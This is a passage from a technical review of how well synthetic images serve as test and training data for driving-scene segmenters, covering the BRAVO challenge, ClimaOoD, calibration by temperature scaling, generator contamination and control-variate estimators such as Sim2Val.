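The choice of objects is odd for a driving test. Of the 42 kinds, 16 are wild animals, including a dolphin and a polar bear, and about 20 are furniture or household goods. There are no tyres, fallen branches, dogs or deer. Most of the listed objects don't resemble anything in Cityscapes, which may make them easy to flag. An object that looks like a known class, such as a horse trailer or a mobility scooter, is probably harder. The list also includes "baby", so a segmenter that confidently labels a baby "person" loses points. POC's 25 kinds, which include wild animals and rubbish bags, are closer to what drivers encounter.

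### The BRAVO challenge of 2024

The 40 segmenters in GenVal had no special means of detecting unknown objects. The 2024 BRAVO challenge, organised by Vu and colleagues, tested more capable models. Entrants in its main track could train only on Cityscapes. The test had two real subsets, ACDC and SegmentMeIfYouCan, and four synthetic ones made from Cityscapes validation images: 500 with raindrops on the lens, 308 with light flares, 329 with random backgrounds and 656 with unknown objects painted in by GenVal.

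Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, list the scores of 18 entries on all six subsets. Calculating Spearman's rank correlation from these scores shows whether the entries rank alike on synthetic and real images:

| Synthetic subset | Real subset | All 18 entries | Without the winners' six DINOv2 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens | ACDC | 0.94 | 0.95 |
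| Random backgrounds | ACDC | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Light flares | ACDC | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Painted unknown objects | SegmentMeIfYouCan | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The entries ranked in nearly the same order on the first three subsets as they did in real bad weather, although none of those subsets imitates night, fog or snow. This fits the earlier suspicion that such tests mostly measure how well a model handles damaged images in general.

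For unknown objects, the correlation of 0.67 is close to the 0.69 that Vu and colleagues report, but it depends entirely on the winning team's six entries built on DINOv2, which took the top six places on both the painted and the real objects. Among the other 12 entries, the order on painted objects was unrelated to the order on real ones. With so few entries, a true correlation of 0.5 could still produce this result by chance. Some of the entries also share components, and two have identical scores on both object subsets.

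The scoring may also be a cause. On painted objects, an entry's score combines detection of the unknown objects with mIoU and calibration on the rest of the picture, while the score on real objects covers detection alone. Among the same 12 entries, the ranking on painted objects correlates at 0.70 with the ranking on ACDC, where detecting unknown objects doesn't count. For example, an entry called Physically Feasible Semantic Segmentation scored 63.6 on ACDC and 43.1 on painted objects, but only 20.9 on real ones. A fair test would compare the detection scores alone, but Kerssies and colleagues report these only as an average over the two object subsets.

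Their results also show that a segmenter can detect unknown objects well but still give high confidence to its mistakes on known classes, such as labelling a pedestrian "pole". They combined the same large DINOv2 network with two decoders, which turn the network's features into labels. With the Mask2Former decoder, it was the best entry at detecting unknown objects, with an average AUROC of 98.8% and an FPR95 of 4.5%. But on known classes, its confidence was a poor guide to which pixels it had labelled correctly. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of its correct pixels also accepted 64% of its wrong ones, compared with 38% for the simple linear decoder.

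### Unknown objects in bad weather

*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates both the weather and the unknown object, whereas neither GenVal nor the BRAVO challenge painted unknown objects into bad weather. Its test set has 1,200 images with 93 kinds of object, in six settings, from city streets to tunnels, and six conditions: clear, cloudy, rain, fog, snow and night. The method first generates the street from a mask and a prompt, much as GenVal does. A second network then proposes boxes on the drivable area, with larger boxes closer to the car, and a diffusion model paints an object into each.

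Liu and colleagues compared their images with RoadAnomaly21. The correlation for entropy was 0.86, and it fell to 0.77 when they left out the rule that ties a box's size to its distance. They take this as evidence that realistic placement matters, but GenVal's random boxes reached 0.94 against the same real photographs. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, because GenVal's comes from 40 segmenters, while the *ClimaOoD* paper benchmarks four detectors. If the *ClimaOoD* correlations cover only those four, the 95% interval for 0.86 runs from −0.58 to almost 1, and the drop to 0.77 is too small to be evidence that placement matters.

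The table gives each detector's FPR95 in per cent. The ClimaOoD figures are averages over the six settings, calculated from the detailed results:

| Detector | RoadAnomaly21 (real, clear) | ClimaOoD, clear | ClimaOoD, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 2.4 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| UNO | 6.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| RPL | 7.2 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| RbA | 8.4 | 23.6 | 25.3 |

Mask2Anomaly is the best of the four detectors on the real photographs in RoadAnomaly21, but on the synthetic images in ClimaOoD its false-positive rate is more than three times that of UNO and RPL. Someone who chose a detector by its ClimaOoD results would have rejected it. The two sets also differ in how much of the image the unknown objects fill, 13.8% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21 but only 2.4% in ClimaOoD, and small objects are harder to detect.

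This difference in size also makes AP hard to compare between the two sets. If FPR95 were 10% on both, about 60% of the flagged pixels would belong to unknown objects in RoadAnomaly21 but only about 19% in ClimaOoD, because unknown objects make up a smaller share of its pixels.

Liu and colleagues' introduction says that bad weather raises the average FPR95 from 7.8% to 11.0%, but their detailed results show a much smaller rise, from 14.5% to 15.4%. When de Jorge's team painted objects into real bad-weather photographs from ACDC, Mask2Anomaly's false-positive rate grew twelvefold, while ClimaOoD's generated bad weather raises it by about a twentieth. Some of the twelvefold increase may come from ACDC's different camera and country. Still, ClimaOoD's rain and darkness may be too mild for these detectors, in which case the test would overstate their reliability in bad weather.

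The comparison with real data can't settle this, since RoadAnomaly21 shows clear weather. *DriveOSS* (2026) contains 52 real recorded driving scenes, some at night or in rain or snow, and its test scenes include labelled unknown objects. But its benchmark is for 3D perception, so researchers would have to adapt it before using it to check images like those in ClimaOoD.

### Calibration error and temperature

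For known classes, the main question is calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the pixels into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of pixels in bin b and N the total. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pixels have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of their labels are right, while the other 200 have an average confidence of 65% and half of their labels are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 7%.

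Weighting by pixels can hide a dangerous error. If pedestrians cover 1% of the pixels, and the segmenter is 95% confident about them but right only 60% of the time, the error adds at most 0.35 percentage points to the ECE. Within a bin, too much confidence about pedestrians can cancel out too little confidence about the road. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a version that gives every bin the same weight, which would be 10% in the example. It uses a third version that accounts for distance to the nearest object border, where confidence is often wrong.

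A high ECE can come from underconfidence. One BRAVO entry, Ensemble C, had an mIoU of 73.9 and an ECE of 52.7%. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of pixels a model gets wrong, which must be far below half at that mIoU, so this entry's stated confidence is mostly too low. Yet it was among the best at giving its wrong pixels lower confidence than its right ones. A planner that compares the confidence of different pixels could use its output as it is, but one that brakes whenever confidence falls below 50% would brake almost constantly.

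Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for a wrong level of confidence. It divides all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p = softmax(z / T).

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top class has a confidence of 87% at a temperature of T = 1 and 67% at T = 2. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the classes stay in the same order, so the labels and mIoU don't change. The tester normally chooses T by minimising the average negative log probability of the correct class on labelled images.

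Using a single temperature for all images assumes that they are all alike, which *DA-Cal* (2026) calls unrealistic when conditions change. A temperature that suits a sunny street will usually be too low for the same street at night. Generated images might help by supplying labelled night scenes for choosing T.

### Tuning confidence on generated images

Loiseau and colleagues tried this with their 40 segmenters. They chose temperatures on the generated images of each condition, then measured the ECE on the real photographs from ACDC and the Indian Driving Dataset. In a further experiment, they asked ChatGPT for cities and kinds of weather that would represent the whole world, and tuned on a mixture of 28 such prompts. The table shows the share of segmenters whose ECE on real images improved:

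| Images used for tuning | India | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images of that condition | 72.5% | 92.5% | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Mixture of 28 places and kinds of weather | 78.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same mixture without rain | – | – | 100% | – | – |

These are high success rates, but a segmenter counts as improved even if its ECE falls only from 40% to 39%. The paper's charts also show the fall in error relative to its starting value, so a fall from 40% to 20% appears as a 50% improvement. An error of 20% would still be far too high for a planner that uses the stated confidence without correcting it. Judging whether the tuned segmenters are fit for use would require the final ECE of each, preferably by class.

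It may also be easy to improve a little. A segmenter trained on fair weather is often too confident in bad weather, and then almost any temperature slightly above 1 helps. The results of the mixture fit this explanation. Images of Cairo, sandstorms and spring did at least as well as images of the condition in question, and for rain the mixture worked even without rain. Loiseau and colleagues see this as a sign that their method generalises. It could equally mean that tuning on any unfamiliar street lowers confidence by a useful amount, and that the generated rain adds little. (The 78.6% is also impossible with 40 segmenters, so the experiment with the mixture probably used fewer.)

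A simple control would be to apply the same temperature, say 1.5, to every segmenter and count how many improve. In a related comparison in the paper, temperatures chosen on ordinary Cityscapes images did clearly worse than those chosen on generated images. This shows that the tuning images have to be harder than fair-weather photographs, but not that they have to show the right weather.

The main chart compares tuning on generated images with tuning on real ones, but the method gave the generated images an advantage. Loiseau and colleagues fitted one temperature per class for the generated images and only one per segmenter for the real images. With generated images, a pixel labelled "road" could therefore get a different temperature from one labelled "person". Tuning on real images still worked better overall, so the true gap may be larger than the chart suggests.

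In an appendix, the researchers match the methods by fitting a single temperature per segmenter on the generated images too. This still improved calibration, so the benefit doesn't depend on using a separate temperature for each class. Compared with a single temperature, separate temperatures worked better for the more robust segmenters and worse for the weaker ones. In the main chart, the more robust segmenters seemed to gain most from generated weather images, and the researchers suggest that robustness and calibration may be linked. The use of separate temperatures may explain at least part of that pattern.

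Tuning may not need many real images. Kirscher and colleagues used 50 for each of their datasets, including Cityscapes, and their results largely stabilised from about 25. They tested bad weather only with artificial corruptions, but if 25 real images are also enough for such conditions, one person could label that many night images in about two weeks at ACDC's rate of 3.3 hours each. Generated images would then be most useful for conditions such as floods, where even 25 photographs are hard to get.

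## Training on synthetic images and its effect on the test

Choosing a temperature on generated images changes only a segmenter's confidence. Developers can go further and train the segmenter on synthetic images. If it then does better on real streets, that doesn't show that the same images would make a good test. A training image only has to move the network's weights in a useful direction, and developers can check whether it did by testing on photographs later. When synthetic images are used as the test, the score is the result, so any error in it carries into the conclusion.

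### Training a detector on painted objects

Loiseau and colleagues retrained the last layers of RbA, a detector of unknown objects, on the objects they had painted into Cityscapes scenes. They then tested it on the real photographs in RoadAnomaly21 with two backbone networks, Swin-B and the larger Swin-L. For comparison, they also tested a version of RbA trained on objects cut from COCO photographs and pasted into street scenes.

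| Objects added in training | FPR95 with Swin-B | FPR95 with Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| Pasted COCO objects | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| 656 hand-picked painted images | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| All 23,040 painted images | 8.2% | 8.3% |

All three additions cut false alarms by roughly 30% for Swin-B and 45% for Swin-L, and the differences between them are too small to be meaningful on 100 photographs. Loiseau and colleagues conjecture that training needs less realism than testing, where scores on the hand-picked images had tracked real scores better. This is plausible because even a badly pasted refrigerator is an example of something that is neither a car nor a road. But the full set is 35 times as large as the hand-picked one, so quantity may have made up for the bad pictures. Training on 656 images drawn at random would have separated the effect of quantity from that of quality.

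### What Cityscape-Adverse did as a test and as training data

Cityscape-Adverse, the 2024 dataset of edited Cityscapes photographs, allows a more direct comparison because Suryanto and colleagues used the same editing model to make both test and training images. They tested three convolutional networks (DeepLabV3+, ICNet and DDRNet) and three transformers (SegFormer, SETR and Mask2Former) on the eight edited conditions. They also edited the 2,975 Cityscapes training photographs in the same eight ways, without checking the results by hand, and retrained the networks on them. For comparison, they used GenVal to generate another training set showing the same conditions.

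The table gives the average mIoU of each group of three. The first column of scores is for edited validation images, and the rest are for real photographs from ACDC.

| Condition | Networks | Edited images, before retraining | Real images, before retraining | Real images, trained on edits | Real images, trained on GenVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Convolutional | 64.2 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 32.5 |
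| Rain | Transformers | 68.5 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 37.1 |
| Fog | Convolutional | 68.2 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 45.1 |
| Fog | Transformers | 69.8 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 49.5 |
| Snow | Convolutional | 26.5 | 44.1 | 49.0 | 26.4 |
| Snow | Transformers | 57.1 | 54.1 | 59.3 | 32.2 |
| Night | Convolutional | 55.8 | 15.8 | 34.6 | 16.2 |
| Night | Transformers | 67.5 | 29.3 | 40.4 | 22.8 |

The edited night images were much too easy as a test. Some of the difference from ACDC comes from its camera and country, since the same networks scored about 18 points lower on ACDC's clear-weather photographs than on Cityscapes. Comparing each night score with the clear-weather score from the same dataset allows for this. By that measure, real darkness lowered the convolutional networks' scores by 44 points and edited darkness by only 23. For the transformers, the drops were 33 and 11 points. Edited snow was too hard, lowering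 both groups' scores by roughly three times as much as real snow did.

The "sunny" edits lowered the average score of the six networks by 23 points, compared with 17 for the night edits, even though Cityscapes contains many sunny streets. The cause is probably a change the editing model made to the colours.

Although the edited night images were very misleading as a test, they were the most useful for training. They presumably account for most of the gains on real night images, which were 19 points for the convolutional networks and 11 for the transformers. Both groups gained about 5 points in real snow, and their scores changed little in rain and fog.

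Other real datasets show the same pattern. On Night Driving, a set of 50 labelled night photographs, the convolutional networks improved from 27.1 to 53.7 and the transformers from 48.1 to 57.0. On Dark Zurich, another night dataset, the convolutional networks improved from 14.5 to 33.9 and the transformers from 26.7 to 37.4. On BDD100K, which mixes conditions, the convolutional networks gained 6 points but the transformers only about 1. On the street photographs in Mapillary Vistas, neither group gained more than about a point. On those in ApolloScape, the convolutional networks gained 3.5 points while the transformers lost slightly.

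GenVal's snow and night images, by contrast, rank segmenters fairly well, but training on GenVal images made the networks worse in nearly every condition. Suryanto and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, blame a lack of realism, but GenVal's low resolution and misplaced outlines could explain the loss just as well. The convolutional networks also fell from 59.5 to 37.6 on clear-weather ACDC photographs, so poorly generated snow or darkness can't be the whole reason. The claim that training needs less realism may therefore hold for training a detector to flag unfamiliar objects, but not for training a segmenter to locate boundaries such as the edge of a kerb.

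Training on synthetic weather can also have no effect. When Tijink and colleagues used CascadeRS to add rain to 9% of the training images, SegFormer's mIoU in real rain stayed at about 43.

Suryanto and colleagues didn't compare their edits with simple darkening or other ordinary changes to the photographs, so it is unclear how much of the night gain required a diffusion model. In image classification, *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) found that traditional augmentation could achieve most of the largest gains seen with synthetic images when the number of training steps was the same.

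### Results from 2026

Training on rendered images works much better than it used to, largely because segmenters now start from networks pretrained on huge collections of real images. In *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) combined CLIP and DINOv2, kept both frozen, and trained the rest of the segmenter on street scenes from GTA5. The segmenter scored 71.3 on Cityscapes, 62.5 on BDD100K and 72.0 on Mapillary without training on photographs from any of them.

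This is close to what ordinary segmenters achieve on Cityscapes after training on its own photographs (about 80 for the better ones in the GenVal list). When trained on real photographs instead of rendered images, the same method scored 67.6 on BDD100K and 78.5 on Mapillary, so using the rendered set still lowers the score by 5 to 7 points. The game also accounts for only part of the 71.3, since CLIP and DINOv2 supplied most of the network's knowledge of what real objects look like. Bai and colleagues' tests in bad weather start from real training photographs. Searches up to October 2026 found no recent score for a segmenter trained on GTA5 and tested on ACDC, which would be more relevant.

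An entry to the 2026 UG2+ challenge suggests that test scores can mislead even when all the test images are real. The challenge uses fixed outdoor cameras, ten classes and five kinds of image damage: blur, darkness, snow, haze and glare. In *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared more than 45 configurations on 103 validation scenes. SegFormer-B5 scored 65.7 on those scenes but only 49.9 on the 38 test scenes. (The abstract gives the loss as 16.1 points, but these scores differ by 15.8.) Their own entry, built on the smaller SegMAN-S, fell from 66.4 to 59.9.

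Xu and colleagues blame overfitting to the validation scenes. The test scenes may also be harder, although this wouldn't explain why one model lost more than twice as much as the other. With so few test scenes, a handful of difficult ones could have a large effect.

One paper reports that adding artificial weather to half of the clean training images raised the validation score from 65.7 to 66.4, while adding it to all of them lowered the score to 64.5. Elsewhere, however, the paper attributes the same rise to a change in the network, which left the test score at 59.9. The researchers also matched the proportions of blur, darkness and other effects to those in the test set. A developer preparing for real roads doesn't know those proportions in advance, so even this small gain may overstate the benefit.

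### When training and test images share a generator

A generator leaves regularities in its images, such as a particular texture for snow or a typical outline for cars. A segmenter trained on these images can learn the regularities as well as what the weather looks like. If the test images come from the same generator, learning either one raises the score, but only learning the weather helps on the road. This is contamination, and it can occur even if no test image was in the training set.

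For example, DeepLabV3+ scored 22.3 on edited snow and 44.3 on real snow before retraining. After training on the photographs and their edits together, it scored 70.5 on edited snow and 50.8 on real snow, gains of 48 and 6.5 points. The synthetic test had underestimated its score on real snow by 22 points before retraining and overestimated it by 20 afterwards. A team using the synthetic test with a pass mark of 60 would have approved the retrained segmenter. The training and test edits used different Cityscapes photographs, so the network could not have memorised the streets, but both sets were made with the same editing model and prompts.

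Training on synthetic images can improve a model's score more on real images than on the generator's own. After training on edited images, SegFormer rose from 63.4 to 70.5 on edited night images and from 18.5 to 34.6 on real ones. The edited night images were already so easy that there was little left to gain. After training, the score on them was still 36 points higher than the score on real night images.

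Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured the effect more directly, though on pictures of general objects. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared scores on a generator's own test images with scores on real ones, after training on images from that generator:

| Generator | Released | Score on the generator's own images | Score on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
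| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 71.2 | 49.3 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 88.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 93.7 | 12.6 |

Anyone who chose among these by the synthetic score would pick the worst. The gap also grows with newer generators. In their main experiment, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained image classifiers on the output of thirteen generators from 2022 to 2025, and accuracy on real photographs tended to fall as the generators became newer. They found that newer generators produce more attractive but less varied images. Test images from the same narrow range are therefore easy for the trained classifier, while real images fall outside that range. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) similarly found that synthetic trauma images were easier to separate by class than real ones.

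These results are for training on generated images alone, and mixing in photographs should reduce the gap. The choice of generator also depends on the task. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), detectors trained only on photographs edited by a Qwen model reached an average precision of 54.9 on camouflaged objects, compared with 30.0 for detectors trained on Flux.2 Dev's edits. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting to generation artefacts that real images lack. Qwen may have done better here because an edit keeps much of the original photograph.

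In theory, there is no limit to how misleading a synthetic score can be. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove this for two-class classifiers. A flexible enough network could be right wherever synthetic images lie and wrong on real images that the generator doesn't cover, even if the average distance between the two sets of images is very small. Using synthetic counterparts of ImageNet photographs, they built a classifier with an error of 99.25% on the real images and at most 0.5% on the synthetic ones.

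Nobody would build such a classifier by accident, and Odunlami and colleagues found that synthetic and real errors rise and fall together among ordinarily trained networks. Still, the proof shows that a good synthetic score doesn't guarantee good performance on real images without some assumption about how the network's behavior on the two kinds of image is related. Contamination weakens that assumption because it can lead the network to treat them differently.

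This also limits the earlier evidence on ranking. The 40 segmenters in GenVal had trained only on Cityscapes photographs, so none had an advantage on the generated test images. A segmenter trained on GenVal snow may well score higher than one that was not on generated snow, but lower on real snow. Similarly, the BRAVO challenge's 656 images with objects painted by GenVal appear to be the same hand-picked images that Loiseau and colleagues used to train RbA, so the challenge would test that detector on its own training data.

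### Blind spots in common

A segmenter that never trained on generated images can still share training data with the generator. GenVal's ControlNet and the 40 segmenters all learned from the same Cityscapes photographs. If those photographs contain almost no wheelchairs, the generator may draw wheelchairs badly or not at all, and the segmenters may fail to recognise them. The test then leaves out a scene that the segmenters would get wrong.

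Newer segmenters could have this problem on a larger scale, because the image collections used to train DINOv2, CLIP and Stable Diffusion probably overlap, or at least lack many of the same things.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of street scene and a segmenter fails on 10 of them. If a generator can't draw 10 kinds, and these are unrelated to the segmenter's weaknesses, a test made with it will include nine of the failures on average. If a second generator also can't draw 10 kinds, but the segmenter fails on 8 of those, the test will include only two. Both generators cover 90 of the 100 kinds, and generating more images with either would not add the missing ones.

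None of the studies above measures this effect, although others may have. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* comes closest. It trained its generators only on the classifiers' own training images, but it measures whether the generated images improve a classifier, not whether a test made from them would miss the classifier's failures. The BRAVO results are weak evidence that shared pretraining didn't distort the top of the ranking, since the six entries built on DINOv2 ranked highest on both painted and real objects. But the results can't show whether the painted objects made those entries look better than they are.

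### Keeping training and test apart

A team can check for contamination by training two segmenters, A on images from generator 1 and B on images from generator 2, then testing both on new images from each generator. If S(A,1) is the score of segmenter A on generator 1's images, the average advantage on a segmenter's own generator is

½ · [(S(A,1) − S(A,2)) − (S(B,1) − S(B,2))].

For example, if A scores 70 and 56 on the two generators' images and B scores 58 and 66, the advantage is ½ · (14 + 8), or 11 points. Any overall difference in difficulty between the generators' images, or in quality between the segmenters, cancels out. The check requires no real images, but it doesn't measure how either segmenter would score on the road. A similar comparison could test for shared pretraining by scoring two segmenters, one built on DINOv2 and one without it, on images from a diffusion model and a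 graphics engine.

A fuller experiment would also show whether the training helped in reality:

1. Before any training, set aside labelled photographs of the target condition. Separate them from the training photographs by place or by drive, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Nobody may use them to write prompts, choose the share of synthetic images or decide when to stop training.
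2. Train the same segmenter three times for the same number of steps: on photographs alone, on photographs with ordinary changes such as darkening and blur, and on photographs with images from generator 1.
3. Test all three on new images from generator 1, on images from generator 2 and on the photographs set aside.

If training on generator 1's images raises only the score on generator 1's images, the segmenter has probably learned features specific to that generator. A gain on both generators' images but not on the photographs suggests that it has learned features common to synthetic images. A gain on the photographs is evidence of a real improvement. The second training run shows whether simpler changes would have achieved the same gain.

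The training images and the test images should come from different kinds of generator. CosXLEdit, the model behind Cityscape-Adverse, is descended from SDXL, so training on Cityscape-Adverse and testing on GenVal's SDXL images would only partly separate the two. It would be better to pair a diffusion model with a physical fog model or a graphics engine. The source photographs should also differ, or the test may reuse street layouts that the segmenter has seen in training.

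There may be no photographs of floods to set aside for testing. A team that trains on generated floods can still test on rendered ones, but if the score rises on both, the team can't tell whether the segmenter has become better at recognising real floodwater or only synthetic floodwater.

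## Combining many synthetic images with a few real ones

For night, rain and snow, a team can usually get perhaps 100 labelled photographs, but not the thousands needed for a precise error rate. It can make 10,000 synthetic images cheaply, but the error rate measured on them may be wrong by a factor of three. Pooling the two sets doesn't help. If a segmenter misses 12% of pedestrians in 100 real images and 7% in 1,000 synthetic ones, the pooled rate is about 7.5%, close to the synthetic figure. Control variates, an old statistical method, estimate the error rate from the real images and use the synthetic ones only to correct for chance in which real images the team got.

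### Correcting for an unlucky sample

The team needs a synthetic twin for each of its n real images, showing the same scene, and N further synthetic images made in the same way. It runs the segmenter on all of them and computes

estimate = F − β · (G − G′).

F is the mean error on the real images, G the mean error on their twins, G′ the mean error on the further synthetic images, and β a weight.

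Suppose the errors are 12% on the real images, 8% on the twins and 7% on the further images. The synthetic errors are clearly too low. But the error is one point higher on the twins than on the further images, so the team probably drew slightly hard scenes, which makes the real 12% a little too high. With β = 0.9, the estimate is 12 − 0.9 × (8 − 7), or 11.1%. A generator that made every image easier by the same amount would lower G and G′ equally and leave the estimate unchanged.

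The best weight is

β = N/(n + N) · r · σ_F/σ_G,

where σ_F and σ_G are the standard deviations of the real and synthetic errors, and r is the correlation across images between the two. With this weight, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_F²/n) · (1 − r² · N/(n + N)).

The first factor is the variance from the real images alone. Dividing n by the second factor gives the number of real images that would be equally precise without any synthetic ones. For n = 100:

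| Correlation across images | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Unlimited N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 109 | 117 | 119 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 122 | 149 | 155 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 147 | 239 | 273 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 182 | 557 | 940 | 1,026 |

At a correlation of 0.6, adding 10,000 synthetic images to 100 real ones gives about the same precision as 155 real images, and another million synthetic images would add the equivalent of only one more. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) make the same criticism of methods of this kind in robotics, that while real data stay scarce, precision doesn't improve as quickly as the amount of simulated data grows.

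### Which correlation counts

GenVal's correlation of 0.85 in snow and at night was measured across 40 models, so r cannot be inferred from it. A generator could lower every segmenter's score in proportion to its weakness on real images, which would give a perfect correlation across models, and still make its drawing errors on random images. A given segmenter's errors on the synthetic images would then not match its errors on the corresponding real ones, and r would be close to zero. Adding the synthetic images to 100 real ones would give an estimate hardly more precise than the 100 real images alone.

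The closest available figures come from the earlier experiment with vid2vid twins of Cityscapes photographs, where the correlation across images was 0.403 for mIoU and about 0.7 for cars and people separately. With those correlations, 100 real images would be equivalent to 119 for mIoU and 194 for cars or people. A team that used 0.85 in the formula when the true correlation was 0.403 would think it had the equivalent of 351 images, and its margin of error would be little more than half as wide as it should be.

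The pairs themselves give a rough estimate of r, so a figure from elsewhere is unnecessary. If 100 pairs show a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, so the 100 real images could be equivalent to anywhere from 126 to 201 real images used alone.

A badly chosen weight can also make the estimate less precise. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* that when the two kinds of error vary by similar amounts, a weight of 1 helps only if their correlation is above ½, and a weight of ½ only if it is above ¼. With r = 0.403 and a weight of 1, combining the 10,000 synthetic images with 100 real ones would give an estimate about as precise as one from 83 real images alone.

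### An error that can be averaged

The method estimates a mean over images, but mIoU isn't one, because benchmarks such as Cityscapes pool the pixels from all images before computing each class's IoU. Suppose that in one image the prediction, the mask or both assign 100 pixels to "person", and the two agree on 90 of them. In another image, they agree on 1 of 10. Pooling the pixels gives an IoU of 91/110, or 0.83, while the mean of the two images' IoUs is 0.50. Control variates can be extended to ratios of sums, but the simple formulas above no longer apply.

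The team therefore has to choose another measure of error. The share of mislabelled pixels in each image is easy to average but mostly reflects road, buildings and sky. An IoU per image and class is closer to the usual score, but it needs a rule for images that don't contain the class. For safety, counting objects probably makes most sense, for example by recording a miss when the segmenter labels less than half of a pedestrian's pixels "person". Pedestrians in the same image share its light and weather, so the calculation should still treat each image as one sample.

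When errors are counted as misses, a difference between the synthetic and real error rates becomes a problem again, because it limits how well the two kinds of error can correlate. Suppose a segmenter misses 5% of pedestrians in real images and 1% in synthetic ones. Even if every pedestrian it misses in a synthetic image is also one it misses in the real twin, the correlation can't exceed 0.44, because most of the real misses have no synthetic counterpart. A finer synthetic measure, such as the share of each pedestrian's pixels that the segmenter gets right, might correlate better with real misses. The method allows this because it doesn't require real and synthetic errors to be measured on the same scale.

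### Finding the twins

A team that has labelled 100 night photographs can generate a synthetic twin from each mask. It is harder to ensure that the 10,000 further images show the same mix of scenes as the pairs, which the method requires. If they are generated from Cityscapes masks, they will have daytime traffic. If the segmenter's synthetic error averages 8% on night-time layouts and 5% on daytime ones, then with β = 0.9 the estimate will be 2.7 points too low on average. Generating more images will not reveal this bias.

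One way around this is to run a segmenter over unlabelled night video from the same roads and use its output as masks. The twins would also have to be generated from predicted masks, or the two synthetic sets would again differ.

Twins can also be rendered, like the Virtual KITTI 2 scenes that Safaei and colleagues used. They did not measure how a segmenter's errors correlate across such pairs, but someone could. *C-DFF* (2026) calls the quality of the pairing a "first-order requirement" because misaligned pairs inflate the differences it measures. Poor pairing is less harmful for control variates because it doesn't bias the estimate. It does lower the correlation, so the synthetic images save less labelling.

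### Sim2Val

Control variates have been in use for vehicle testing for some years. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, used them to estimate crash rates in simulated overtaking about ten times faster, but everything in that study happened in simulation. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, brought in real drives. They paired recorded drives with reconstructions of the same scenes in a neural simulator, under the same driving software, and added reconstructed drives for which they used no real measurement. They estimated two averages, the nearest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane:

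| Scenes | Pairs | Further simulated drives | Variance cut, nearest vehicle | Variance cut, lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 138 | 781 | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| Curved roads | 75 | 423 | 69.5% | 74.3% |

For the nearest vehicle at intersections, the correlation was 0.995, and the 138 real drives gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. A perfect simulator could have raised that equivalent number only to 919, because with 138 pairs and 781 further drives, the variance can be cut by at most 781/919, or 85%.

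These measures describe driving, not segmentation. The correlation is probably so high because a reconstruction puts the other cars where they were in the recording, so the nearest distance is largely fixed as long as the driving software steers in roughly the same way. Whether a segmenter recognises a pedestrian depends much more on texture and light, which are harder to copy.

Luo and colleagues also tested a case where the simulator was nearly useless. A four-legged robot had to follow speed commands, and its errors in 200 real trials correlated at only 0.07 with those in simulation. Adding 400 simulated trials reduced the variance by 0.3%. They then trained a small network, which they call a metric correlator, on 50 of the paired trials to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62.

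The reported saving is more than a quarter of the real trials, 145 instead of 200, but this leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. Going by the reported variances, the 200 trials gave an estimate about as precise as 212 real trials would have given alone.

The correlator is more attractive when it can learn from other data. On nuPlan, a driving dataset, Luo and colleagues used simulations in which other cars follow fixed paths to estimate the results of simulations in which the cars react, which take more compute. A correlator trained only on other types of scene still improved the correlation. Similarly, a team with many labelled pairs in rain might train a correlator on those and keep all its night pairs for the estimate. For segmentation, the correlator could also use each pedestrian's size and distance, which may predict misses better than the synthetic image does.

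### How much survives a strict interval

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar estimator on a robot arm picking up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials and hundreds of further simulations. When the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by a little over 25%. At 0.59, the reduction was a little over 20%. In a third setting, where the correlation was −0.05, there was no reduction.

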